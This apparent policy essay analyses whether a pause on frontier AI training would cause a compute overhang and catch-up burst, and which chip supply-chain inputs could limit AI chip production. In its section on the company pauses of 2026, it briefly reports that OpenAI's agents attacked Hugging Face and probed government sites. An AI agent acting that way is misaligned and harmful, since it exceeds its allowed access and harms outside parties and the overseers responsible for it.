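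### From the world's stock to one training run

No developer could use the whole stock for a single model. The computing power of a training run is roughly

world stock × developer's share × fraction of its chips in the run × length of the run,

multiplied by the number of operations each chip actually achieves per second. A pause might change any of these.

Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference combined. Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million H100-equivalents and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The three companies together had about 20 to 30 per cent of the total. Google owned around a quarter of all AI compute, but about half of that went to its cloud business, and its laboratory DeepMind probably used slightly less than half. Meta owned a tenth and divided it between frontier AI and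 the systems that choose advertisements and videos. The five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work, particularly for Google and Meta, which do not publish how they split their compute.

The rest runs smaller companies' models, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, and AI for biology, robotics and video. Much of it could move to a frontier developer without any new chips. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the capacity that cloud companies rent out is under long-term contract, so a developer might have to pay other customers to give it up.

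A halt to chip production doesn't by itself cap the size of a training run, because a developer can increase both its share of the world's chips and the share of its own chips that it puts into one run. Suppose a developer has 10 per cent of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents and puts a quarter of its chips into one run of 100 days. At the effective speed used earlier for an H100, the run would total about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 400 times the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Now suppose production stops for three years and the stock falls to 55 per cent of its starting size. If the developer meanwhile doubles its share of the stock and then puts half of its chips into a run of the same length, that run would be 2.2 times as large as the first.

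Before any pause, developers were already increasing these shares. The compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), mainly because developers built larger systems. Three years at that rate would make training runs 69 times larger, while a stock that doubles every nine months grows only 16 times. Even if fabs kept expanding at full speed throughout a pause, a developer would need about four times its earlier share of the world's chips in a single run to get back to the old trend. (Whether developers would try to do that quickly is a question for the next section.)

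There is a limit to the share of the world's compute that developers can take, and without a pause the leading companies might have approached it within a few years. Epoch gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's stock triples. They would have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. A pause might delay this if developers that couldn't train new models had less reason to outbid other buyers for chips, but they would still want chips for inference.

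Chips in a training run must also exchange results constantly, so the size of a run depends partly on how many chips sit in one place or are joined by very fast links. In June 2025 the largest data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch. That was around 2.5 per cent of all the computing power sold by then. The computing power of the largest site has since kept doubling about every seven months, slightly faster than the world's stock. If operators built large sites throughout a training pause, developers could use much of the accumulated stock for big runs soon after the pause ended. A ban on new data centres would limit the size of the largest sites even if chips piled up elsewhere, so developers would have to link several sites or wait for construction.

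Epoch estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips it makes itself. A training cap imposed by the United States alone would therefore cover most of the existing stock.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Research can continue while large training runs are illegal. If it produces a method that reaches the same performance with half the operations, every chip in the stock, however old, becomes twice as useful for training.

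The best-known measurement, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), compared more than 200 language models. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the same chips would be about 23 times as effective for training after a three-year pause. The multiple would be about 6 at the slow end of the range and almost 150 at the fast end.

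Multiplying these gains by the size of the stock gives a rough measure of effective compute. Under the central estimate, effective compute would grow to about 70 times its starting level if chip production stayed constant (3.1 × 23). With no production, it would still rise about 12-fold (0.55 × 23), or threefold at the slow end of the range. If those rates held, better algorithms would increase effective compute more during a pause than three years of constant chip production would.

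They might not hold, because a training cap would also hamper the research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the same innovations on small models and could account for only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had measured. Most of the rest came from a few changes whose advantage grows with the size of the run, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If so, researchers limited to small runs would find fewer improvements and would struggle to tell which ones work at large scale. The 23-fold figure then looks too high for a strict cap. A looser cap, such as the 10²⁵-operation threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, would still allow substantial experiments, and the chips freed from large training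 jobs could run a great many of them.

A cap on training also lets developers keep improving how finished models perform. They can write better software for an AI agent, connect it to more tools, choose more carefully what information it receives, or let it use more computing power on each task. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem half the time, and an automatic test reliably identifies correct answers. At least one of two independent attempts would then succeed 75 per cent of the time, and at least one of four about 94 per cent. In practice the gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Extra attempts don't help with a problem the model can never solve, and many tasks have no reliable test.

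These methods use a lot of inference, which a growing stock of chips makes cheaper. A moratorium that covers only training would therefore let AI systems keep becoming more capable, although the gains might flatten out after a few years without a stronger model to build on. Regulators would find it difficult to extend the rules to such improvements, because a better set of instructions for an agent can be a short text file, which is much harder to detect than a fab that is visible from a satellite.

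## Would the end of a pause bring a burst of catch-up scaling?

Developers who came out of a three-year pause with several times as many chips might resume scaling at their old pace. Or they might scale faster until their training runs were as large as they would have been without the pause. This faster growth is called catch-up scaling, and people who worry about AI but oppose a pause often give it as a reason.

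The argument is older than any of the bills. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that if advanced AI came early, the later stages of its development would probably be slower, "due to less of a compute overhang". More recently Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, listed a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Spelled out, the argument makes four claims:

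1. Computing power limits how capable AI models are.
2. The supply of chips keeps growing during a pause.
3. Developers can quickly move those chips into training once the rules allow it.
4. Sudden progress is more dangerous than the same progress spread over years.

A burst would happen only if the first three claims are true, and it would be especially harmful only if the fourth is true as well. On the second claim, the evidence so far suggests that the stock of chips would be four to seven times larger after a three-year pause that doesn't restrict fabs.

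### Is compute the limit, and how fast could it move?

The policy writer Anton Leicht, who opposes a pause, argues in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that compute is what limits AI progress today. He says developers have found each technical breakthrough about as early as the hardware allowed, so there is little or no overhang now. He thinks hardware has slowed progress enough for people to respond to risks as they appear. A pause could change that, because chips would accumulate while developers couldn't use them.

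*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much slower compute growth would delay AI progress. It builds on a measurement by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of software task AI agents could complete half the time doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the paper's model, that length depends on compute and algorithms, and researchers need compute for experiments to improve the algorithms. If compute grows more slowly, as OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending imply, the model predicts that agents will reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The dates may well be wrong, and the forecast excludes the possibility that AI systems improve themselves without more chips. But if slower compute growth delays progress by four years, a sudden increase in compute should make up some of the delay.

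The size of the burst would depend on how quickly developers can use the chips. A developer with a large site already running could switch much of it from inference to training in days, but would have to turn away paying customers. If the site doesn't exist yet, building it usually takes one to two years, although xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

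Engineers also need practice with large runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives the example of a run of 10²⁸ operations, which would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Nobody seems to know how much better. Suppose each run can be at most ten times larger than the last one that worked, and takes 100 days of training and another 100 of preparation and testing. Three years of the old trend would have brought 69-fold growth. The developer could cover that in two steps, or about 13 months.

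A developer probably wouldn't have enough chips for a training run 69 times the size of its last one before the pause. If the world's stock of chips had grown about sixfold and the developer put half of its chips into one run instead of a quarter, the run could be about 13 times the size. To reach 69 times, the developer would also need more than five times its old share of the world's chips, so a company that began with a tenth would have to control over half. A 13-fold jump would still be a burst, because the developer would make a little under two years' growth at the old rate in one or two steps, which would take roughly seven to 13 months. Better algorithms developed during the pause would add further gains.

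### What happened with other technologies

If overhangs are a general feature of technology, other industries should have had them. A researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, looked for examples in several hundred graphs. The graphs came from the project's own 21 case studies of possible jumps in technological progress and from the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly track a technology's cost and production over time.

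The researcher looked for graphs with a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend line. A case counted only if something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, had caused the pause and better inputs had caused the growth afterwards. The search also covered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

| Case | What happened | Why it is or isn't a precedent |
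|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | Progress stopped in 1939 and jumped in 1963–1965 | Closest match, but records did not quite regain the old trend and soon stalled again |
| Optical cables | A pause, then rapid growth back to the trend | The next generation needed three technical changes at once, so the pause had no outside cause |
| Particle accelerators | Alternating slow and fast periods | Old designs ran out of room and new ones replaced them |
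| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition from 1920 to 1933 | No usable price data, and people drank less afterwards than before |

The history of the land speed record fits the AI argument quite closely. A car's engine largely determines its top speed, as compute is supposed to determine what a model can do. During the Second World War, engineers stopped building record cars but developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get a jet engine until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very quickly for the next two years.

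A reader suggested naval treaties as another case, since the United States built an enormous fleet after the limits of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed. The researcher checked and found something like an overhang in the figures for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian, but not for any other great power. The figures were also unreliable, with some off by about a factor of ten. Countries build warships mainly because they expect or are fighting a war, so the growth is weak evidence that unused technology had built up under the treaties.

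AI Impacts concluded that catch-up growth is at least uncommon, and suggested three reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it after the Asilomar conference the following year. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not come back. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too. AI accounts for a much larger share of demand for advanced chips than racing cars ever did for jet engines.

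The conclusion draws on several hundred graphs but rests on only one usable case. Most technologies never went through a pause imposed from outside, so their graphs can't show what happens when one ends. Of the cases in the table, only land speed and alcohol did, and the alcohol data can't answer the question. For land speed, growth sped up after the pause, but not enough to return fully to the trend.

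One reader of the survey replied that many technologies lack an overhang because progress depends on research into the technology itself, whereas the bottleneck for AI might be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier models. Land speed records fit this argument because faster cars depended on better engines, and of the cases surveyed, they came closest to catch-up growth. But the argument depends on chips improving at their usual pace without frontier developers to pay for them, which is doubtful for a long pause.

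### Old rate or old trend?

*Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, divides the dispute into two questions. The first is whether capabilities resume growing at the old rate after a pause or return to where they would have been without it. The second is whether the restriction ends suddenly or governments lift it gradually. Rapid progress follows only if capabilities can largely catch up and either the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it.

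The essay's forecast for growth after the pause falls between the two extremes. Full catch-up looks unrealistic partly because AI progress leads to further progress. Better models speed up research, earn money for the next round of spending, attract researchers and generate useful data, and a pause interrupts all of this. The interruption would be partial under a cap that covers only training, because companies could still sell finished models and use them for research.

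The economist Li Gan reaches an intermediate answer in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models one AI laboratory from the point where AI can automate software engineering to the point where it beats top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute doubles research speed, so extra compute alone doubles research speed every year. Better AI models speed up research further.

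Let t₀ be the time at which the laboratory would have reached some milestone without a pause, and t the time at which it does so with one. If it pauses for d years, starting at time z, then for every later milestone

2^t = 2^t₀ + 2^z × (2^d − 1),

with all times in years. For a one-year pause at the very start, z is 0 and d is 1, so the last term equals 1. Without a pause the final milestone comes after 1.5 years. With one, 2^t is 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, and t is 1.94 years, or about 23 months. If progress had resumed at its old rate, the laboratory would have finished in month 30, and a full return to trend would have meant month 18. So the pause delays the final milestone by about five months instead of 12, and the laboratory does its 18 months of work in 11.

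The result depends on chips accumulating during the pause. If compute doubled every nine months instead, and the full-speed schedule stayed at 18 months, the final delay would be nearly seven months. If compute stopped growing during the pause and then resumed, everything would arrive exactly a year late, with no catch-up. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, but they show how chip supply can determine whether the same pause ends in a burst.

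Politics would determine whether the restriction ended suddenly. A ceiling on training might expire on a fixed date or once some condition was met. A legislature might repeal it, perhaps because a foreign rival had pulled ahead, or a court might strike it down. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would still need a charter after the pause ended. That looks more like what followed the DNA halt than a return to no rules, and how fast developers could scale would depend on what the charters allowed.

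### Would a burst be worse than steady progress?

Safety researchers mostly learn by studying real models. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argues that very fast progress gives them a bad feedback loop, and that their research would stall during a pause for lack of evidence. A team that has a few weeks with each generation of models, rather than a year, probably can't find faults and test repairs before the next generation arrives. *Cruxes for overhang* adds that time is most valuable late in AI development, when researchers have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. If progress came in a burst, governments and the public would also have less time to adjust.

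In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, an assumption taken from other forecasters. A one-year pause at the start lowers that chance by almost five percentage points, even if the laboratory learns nothing about safety during the year. This is because the laboratory waits with a fairly weak AI model, then spends less time with each of the dangerous ones that follow. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory spends the year holding a much more dangerous model.

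All this assumes that an advance is equally dangerous however fast the laboratory makes it. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up could add risk. People who fear an overhang believe danger does rise this way, so the model can't settle their disagreement with people who don't.

Defenders of a pause answer that if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived within three years, a three-year pause delays it, even if a burst follows. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* makes this point and also considers how quickly developers could use up the overhang. If the last stage before superhuman AI would normally take a couple of years, researchers would lose much of that time only if developers used up the overhang in months, or a year at most. The essay argues that they probably could not. The rough estimate above, in which developers cover not quite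 two years of growth in seven to 13 months, is close to that limit. On those figures, researchers would lose between nine and 15 months of working with steadily improving models, but would have had three extra years to prepare.

The essay also argues that a pause would reduce demand for every input to AI, including chip factories, chip design, research and new staff. If so, developers might come out of it with less compute than they would have had otherwise. The stock estimates are consistent with this. If the stock grew 16-fold without a pause and sixfold with one, a pause would leave developers with less than half the compute they would otherwise have had. A burst would then start from a lower level and have further to go to catch up.

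A reader commenting on the essay estimated a much larger jump. The reader assumed that three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times better, would give 64 times as much compute for the same money after three years. Another 64-fold gain from algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending brought the total to about 32,000. The hardware figure looks far too high. At the historical improvement of 30 per cent a year, a dollar buys only 2.2 times as much compute after three years. With the central estimate of a 23-fold gain from algorithms and the same eightfold rise in spending, the total is about 400. Even that assumes companies keep raising their spending on training while they aren't allowed to do more training.

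A stronger reply in that discussion is that a pause on all AI research is unrealistic, and that a pause on only the largest training runs would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang in place. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, because existing models already make money. Newcomers could also learn what the leading laboratories already know and be ready to compete when the pause ended, so those laboratories would lose some of their advantage. The 90 per cent figure is a guess, but the bills in Congress appear to leave chip factories free to expand.

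*We're Not Ready*, an essay sympathetic to a pause, raises the same concern about bans on large training runs that don't restrict algorithms or hardware. Lifting such a ban might bring "extraordinarily fast progress" and a fiercer international race. Developers might also find a way to scale that the rules don't cover, or the public might decide that the warnings were a false alarm. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware and software as separate overhangs. It concludes that, if advanced AI is close, pausing only software-efficiency work could greatly raise the top speed of later progress. More generally, if a rule restricts one input while the others grow, developers have more to gain when it ends.

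*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* treats the question as secondary, because the speed-up from AI systems taking over AI research would be much larger than any effect of stored compute. But automated researchers run on chips, so a larger stock of chips means more researchers, and the two effects would multiply. Leicht, replying in the comments, thought the companies and investors behind today's AI might not survive a pause and that some chips would move to other uses, which would weaken a burst. He also expected other groups to look for ways of building advanced AI that a pause wouldn't catch, which could be worse.

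### The company pauses of 2026

In 2026 two developers stopped some of their own training for safety reasons. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in new safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

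These cases show that a large developer can stop major training work and restart it within weeks. This partly supports the claim that developers could quickly move chips back into training, although restarting a planned run is easier than attempting one ten times larger.

OpenAI's two-week pause provides almost no evidence about catch-up scaling. A chip stock that doubles every nine months grows by about 4 per cent in two weeks, which is too little to create a meaningful overhang. OpenAI's competitors also kept training, which gave it a reason to resume quickly that it wouldn't have under a rule that bound everyone. And a two-week delay is too small to see in trends in model capabilities, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI made up the lost time or finished everything two weeks late.

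### Raising the cap gradually

A government could avoid a burst by raising the cap in steps instead of removing it all at once. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts suggests this, along with safety audits of training runs, as an alternative to a cap that ends on a set date.

The cap has to rise faster than the stock of chips, or developers will never be able to use all they have. Let the gap be the size of run that developers could carry out divided by the size the cap allows. If the cap doubles every c months and the stock every s months, then

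months to close the gap = log₂(gap) ÷ (1/c − 1/s).

If the stock doubles every nine months and the cap every six, the difference in the brackets is 1/6 − 1/9 = 1/18, so the gap halves every 18 months. A 16-fold gap has to halve four times to close, which takes six years.

| Cap doubles every | Time to close a 4-fold gap | Time to close a 16-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 1½ years |
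| 4½ months | 1½ years | 3 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | 6 years |
| 8 months | 12 years | 24 years |
| 9 months | Never | Never |

A cap that doubles every six months lets training runs grow about fourfold a year, which is almost exactly their trend before any pause. There would be no catch-up scaling, but if the gap is large, the restrictions would last for years after the pause had officially ended. If the cap doubled every three months, the restrictions would end much sooner, but runs could grow 16-fold a year, which would itself be a burst.

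The six-year figure also requires the stock to keep doubling until the end, when it would be 256 times larger than when the release began. Limits on spending and electricity would almost certainly stop that growth sooner. If the stock stopped growing on the day the release began, a cap that doubled every six months would close a 16-fold gap in two years.

### If the pause collapses

A release schedule works only as long as someone enforces it. If a court strikes down the law or a country leaves the agreement, developers can use the whole overhang at once. Starting the release early helps less than one might hope, because the gap would still be fourfold three years into the six-year schedule.

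The pause may also become more likely to collapse as chips build up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the point where the leader stopped. Both countries' compute keeps growing, so after two years the lagging country would need only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, and has to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating.

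In Gan's example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, when the time needed to catch up has fallen below seven months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, neither country would have a reason to sign. These dates depend on payoffs and costs invented for illustration, and the model assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is faster than the recent trend. Slower growth would make the dates later, but the incentive to cheat would still increase with the overhang as long as both countries' compute stocks kept growing.

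The research group Forethought applied similar reasoning to Plan A, a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to restrain AI in 2029, halt frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) considers what happens if the deal breaks down and AI systems begin to improve themselves. It estimates that the accumulated compute would make this self-improvement 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. A year's progress would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

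Those speeds depend heavily on how much research gains from extra compute. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed, so a 25-fold speed-up would take 625 times as much compute. Forethought also points to two dangers that have less to do with speed. More companies and countries would own enough chips to attempt this kind of self-improvement. Plan A also requires companies to publish their new algorithms, including those the agreement forbids, so a country that broke the deal could adopt the forbidden ones immediately.

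Slower chip production would protect against this, but a gradual release doesn't protect against any of it, because the chips stay where they are. If both countries' stocks had stayed constant during the pause in Gan's model, then after two years the country behind would still need at least 12 months to catch up, as it did on the first day.

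## Which suppliers could limit the making of AI chips?

A government that wanted to slow chip production would not have to regulate every company in the supply chain. It could limit one input that AI chips need, at a step with so few suppliers that controlling them controls the output. Analysts call such a step a chokepoint. A useful one would pass five tests:

- Few companies supply the input, so a rule on them covers nearly all production.
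- Chipmakers can't easily replace it or find a new supplier.
- Outsiders can check whether the suppliers are complying.
- A limit reduces the number of AI chips quickly.
- A limit affects AI chips and little else.

A supplier can do very well on one test and badly on another. For example, only ASML sells EUV machines, but limiting its sales would take years to have its full effect and would affect phone chips as well as AI chips.

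### Who supplies what

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI industry. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, below the 1,800 at which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scored 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. A government that acts early in the supply chain therefore tends to have fewer companies to deal with.

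| Input | Main suppliers | Governments with direct power | Delay before fewer AI chips ship | Uses outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | Years | Phones, computers, ordinary memory |
| Optics for those machines | Zeiss, 100% | Germany | Longer than for the machines | The same |
| EUV light sources | ASML's American subsidiary Cymer, with lasers from Trumpf | United States, Germany | Longer than for the machines | The same |
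| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Years for new tools, less for spare parts | Nearly all chips |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC, about 90%; also Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | About 4 months | Phones, computers, networks |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States | At least 2 months, plus stocks | Very few |
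| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90%; also ASE, Amkor and Intel | Taiwan, United States | About 2 months | Few |
| Silicon wafers and photoresist | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic; JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan, Germany | About 4 months, plus stocks | Nearly all chips |

TSMC had 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes cheap chips made with old technology. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90 per cent for the advanced generations that AI chips need.

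EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives the HBM shares, which are also for the second quarter and add up to 101 per cent, presumably because of rounding. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Buyers can evidently switch between these companies quite fast, so limiting one would mostly help the other two. South Korea could limit about 83 per cent of supply through its own companies, but would need the United States to limit Micron. China's CXMT had 9 per cent of the wider memory market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but it doesn't appear among the significant HBM suppliers.

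The table lists the governments whose own laws cover the companies. The United States claims wider power, applying its export rules to some foreign-made equipment that contains American technology. Most of these inputs cross a border before an AI chip is finished. For example, ASML's machines leave the Netherlands, and SK Hynix's memory goes from South Korea to Taiwan for packaging. Governments could therefore begin with export licences, which they already issue, before passing new laws on production.

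TSMC's expansion abroad will gradually change who has power over it. According to 张, the company's chief executive said in October that it was assessing sites in Texas. New American fabs would give the US government more direct control over TSMC and give inspectors more places to visit.

### Suppliers to the fabs and to ASML

Some of ASML's suppliers are as hard to replace as ASML itself. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, counts 5,100 suppliers. One of them, Zeiss, makes all the optics for ASML's lithography machines. In a passage quoted by longform.social, ASML warns that it "would be materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not maintain or expand production. Because Zeiss is German, Germany could stop production of new EUV machines without Dutch help. But ASML could still finish and ship any machines it already had optics for, so a limit on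 Zeiss would take even longer to affect chip production than a limit on ASML.

Other tools are less likely to have a single supplier, but a fab needs all of them. The companies that make them are "complementary rather than interchangeable", according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), because a fab needs complete production lines, service engineers and spare parts. A new line that has EUV machines but no etching tools can't produce chips. American and Japanese companies compete in some of these tools, so both governments would probably have to act. Withholding spare parts and engineers would work sooner than withholding new tools because it affects lines already running.

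Cutting off materials could work even faster. Chip production can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, so there are many possible chokepoints. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a campaign group's guide to the supply chain, points to photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer, whose supply Japanese companies dominate. Once fabs had used up their stocks, a general ban on photoresist would stop chips for cars and medical equipment along with those for AI. A ban on only the resists for EUV would spare older chips, though it would still stop phone processors. Unlike a ban on machine sales, it would affect machines already in place.

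High concentration also does not always mean that an input could limit the making of AI chips. Gallium production, almost all of it in China, scores close to 9,800 on Akimitsu's index. But manufacturers use gallium mainly in power electronics, radio parts and lasers, and the processor in an AI chip is made of silicon.

### What AI chips use up

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. Their share of logic was smaller because phones, computers and network equipment also need advanced processors, while hardly anything except an AI chip needs HBM or this kind of packaging.

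To get these shares, Epoch estimated how many chips each company sold, calculated how much of each component those chips contained, and divided by estimated world supply. It counted wafers in the 3- to 5-nanometre generations. It also allowed for the time between production steps. A fab makes the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before shipping. The memory has to be ready before packaging begins. The delays in the table above are based on these intervals.

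The inputs are uncertain, because chip designers don't publish unit sales by model and TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives slightly different figures, with the four designers using 80 to 85 per cent of packaging after TSMC expanded it, and about 11 per cent of logic. The difference matters little here, because Epoch would have to be wrong by a factor of about seven for AI's shares of packaging and logic to be equal.

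A tax on one of these inputs would probably be a poor substitute for a limit on quantity. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for one input barely changes the cost of the final product, so the danger is losing the input altogether. That holds for packaging, which Epoch AI put at 15 per cent of component costs at the end of 2025. Nvidia spends only about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue on the direct cost of its products, so doubling the price of packaging would add less than four cents to each dollar of revenue. HBM is a partial exception, at 63 per cent of component costs, but even doubling its price would add less than 16 cents, which buyers who can't get enough chips would probably pay.

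### Phones, computers and ordinary memory

The effect on AI of a limit on logic wafers would depend on which customers lost them. If TSMC cut every customer by the same proportion, other products would lose about seven wafers for each wafer lost to AI chips, based on 2025 figures (88 ÷ 12). If TSMC instead sold the remaining wafers to the highest bidder, phone and computer makers might lose far more. Epoch notes that AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers. If they outbid all of them, production would have to fall by 88 per cent before AI chip designers lost any wafers.

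A limit on EUV machines would affect even more products, because makers of ordinary memory use them too. ASML reports that memory companies adopted EUV more widely in 2025. Memory prices have already risen enough to shrink the phone and personal computer markets, and a shortage of EUV machines would eventually raise them further.

Limiting HBM might do the opposite. HBM competes with ordinary memory for wafers, and *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that it needs about three times as many wafers to hold the same amount of data. The paper also estimates that a 25 per cent fall in consumer device shipments would free memory equal to about 7 per cent of world demand, or nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand. These figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 per cent of all memory by the amount of data it holds, and roughly 22 per cent by wafers used. If manufacturers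 moved all those wafers to ordinary memory, its supply would rise by nearly 30 per cent.

This is a rough upper estimate, because factories would need time to convert and might leave some lines idle. Still, phone and computer makers would probably gain from a ban on HBM. Memory companies would lose less than one might expect. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, prices of ordinary memory surged while HBM prices were lower than a year before. But the extra supply of ordinary memory would push its price back down, so the companies would still have reason to object.

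### The shortage of logic wafers in 2026

Epoch's figures for 2025 understate AI's current share of the most advanced wafers. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines at first made mostly phone and computer processors, but in 2026 the main AI chip families from Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving to them. Chiam and colleagues forecast in March that AI would take just under 60 per cent of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Those shares include ordinary processors and network chips for AI servers, which Epoch's 12 per cent leaves out, but this difference can't explain the whole increase.

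TSMC had to build more clean factory space for its machines before it could make more wafers. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reports that its 3-nanometre output reached as many as 175,000 wafers a month and still fell short of demand. An AI company could therefore get more wafers only if another customer took fewer. Chiam and colleagues estimated that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers to AI would provide enough logic for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, if there were also enough memory and packaging.

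As AI's share rises, a limit on these wafers becomes more precise. The next table applies the two calculations above to each estimate.

| Component | Share going to AI | Fall in output before AI loses any, if it outbids everyone | Units lost elsewhere per unit lost to AI, if all lose equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic, 2025 | 12% | 88% | 7 |
| TSMC 3-nanometre logic, 2026 | Just under 60% | Just over 40% | 0.7 |
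| TSMC 3-nanometre logic, 2027 | 86% | 14% | 0.2 |
| HBM and CoWoS packaging, 2025 | Over 90% | Under 10% | 0.1 |

If the 2027 forecast is right, a limit on 3-nanometre wafers would by then be almost as specific to AI as a limit on HBM. This is partly because phone makers are moving to the 2-nanometre generation. AI chips will follow them, so the limit may not stay that specific to AI.

It is less clear that logic became the main bottleneck. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought it had, with memory second and packaging shortages easing. In May, Epoch expected the memory shortage to last through 2027, and wrote that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines in them. In July, TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* also described HBM as the real constraint. It forecast that TSMC's packaging capacity would reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers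 a month by the end of 2026, about twice Epoch's figure for the end of 2025, and that the shortfall would narrow from 20 per cent to 10.

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC's 3nm and 2nm logic processes and its CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply. Most likely, logic has joined memory as a limit on AI chips, while packaging has become somewhat less scarce.

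This matters for a government choosing what to restrict, because an AI chip needs all three components. In simplified form,

AI chips made = the smallest of the numbers that logic, memory and packaging each allow.

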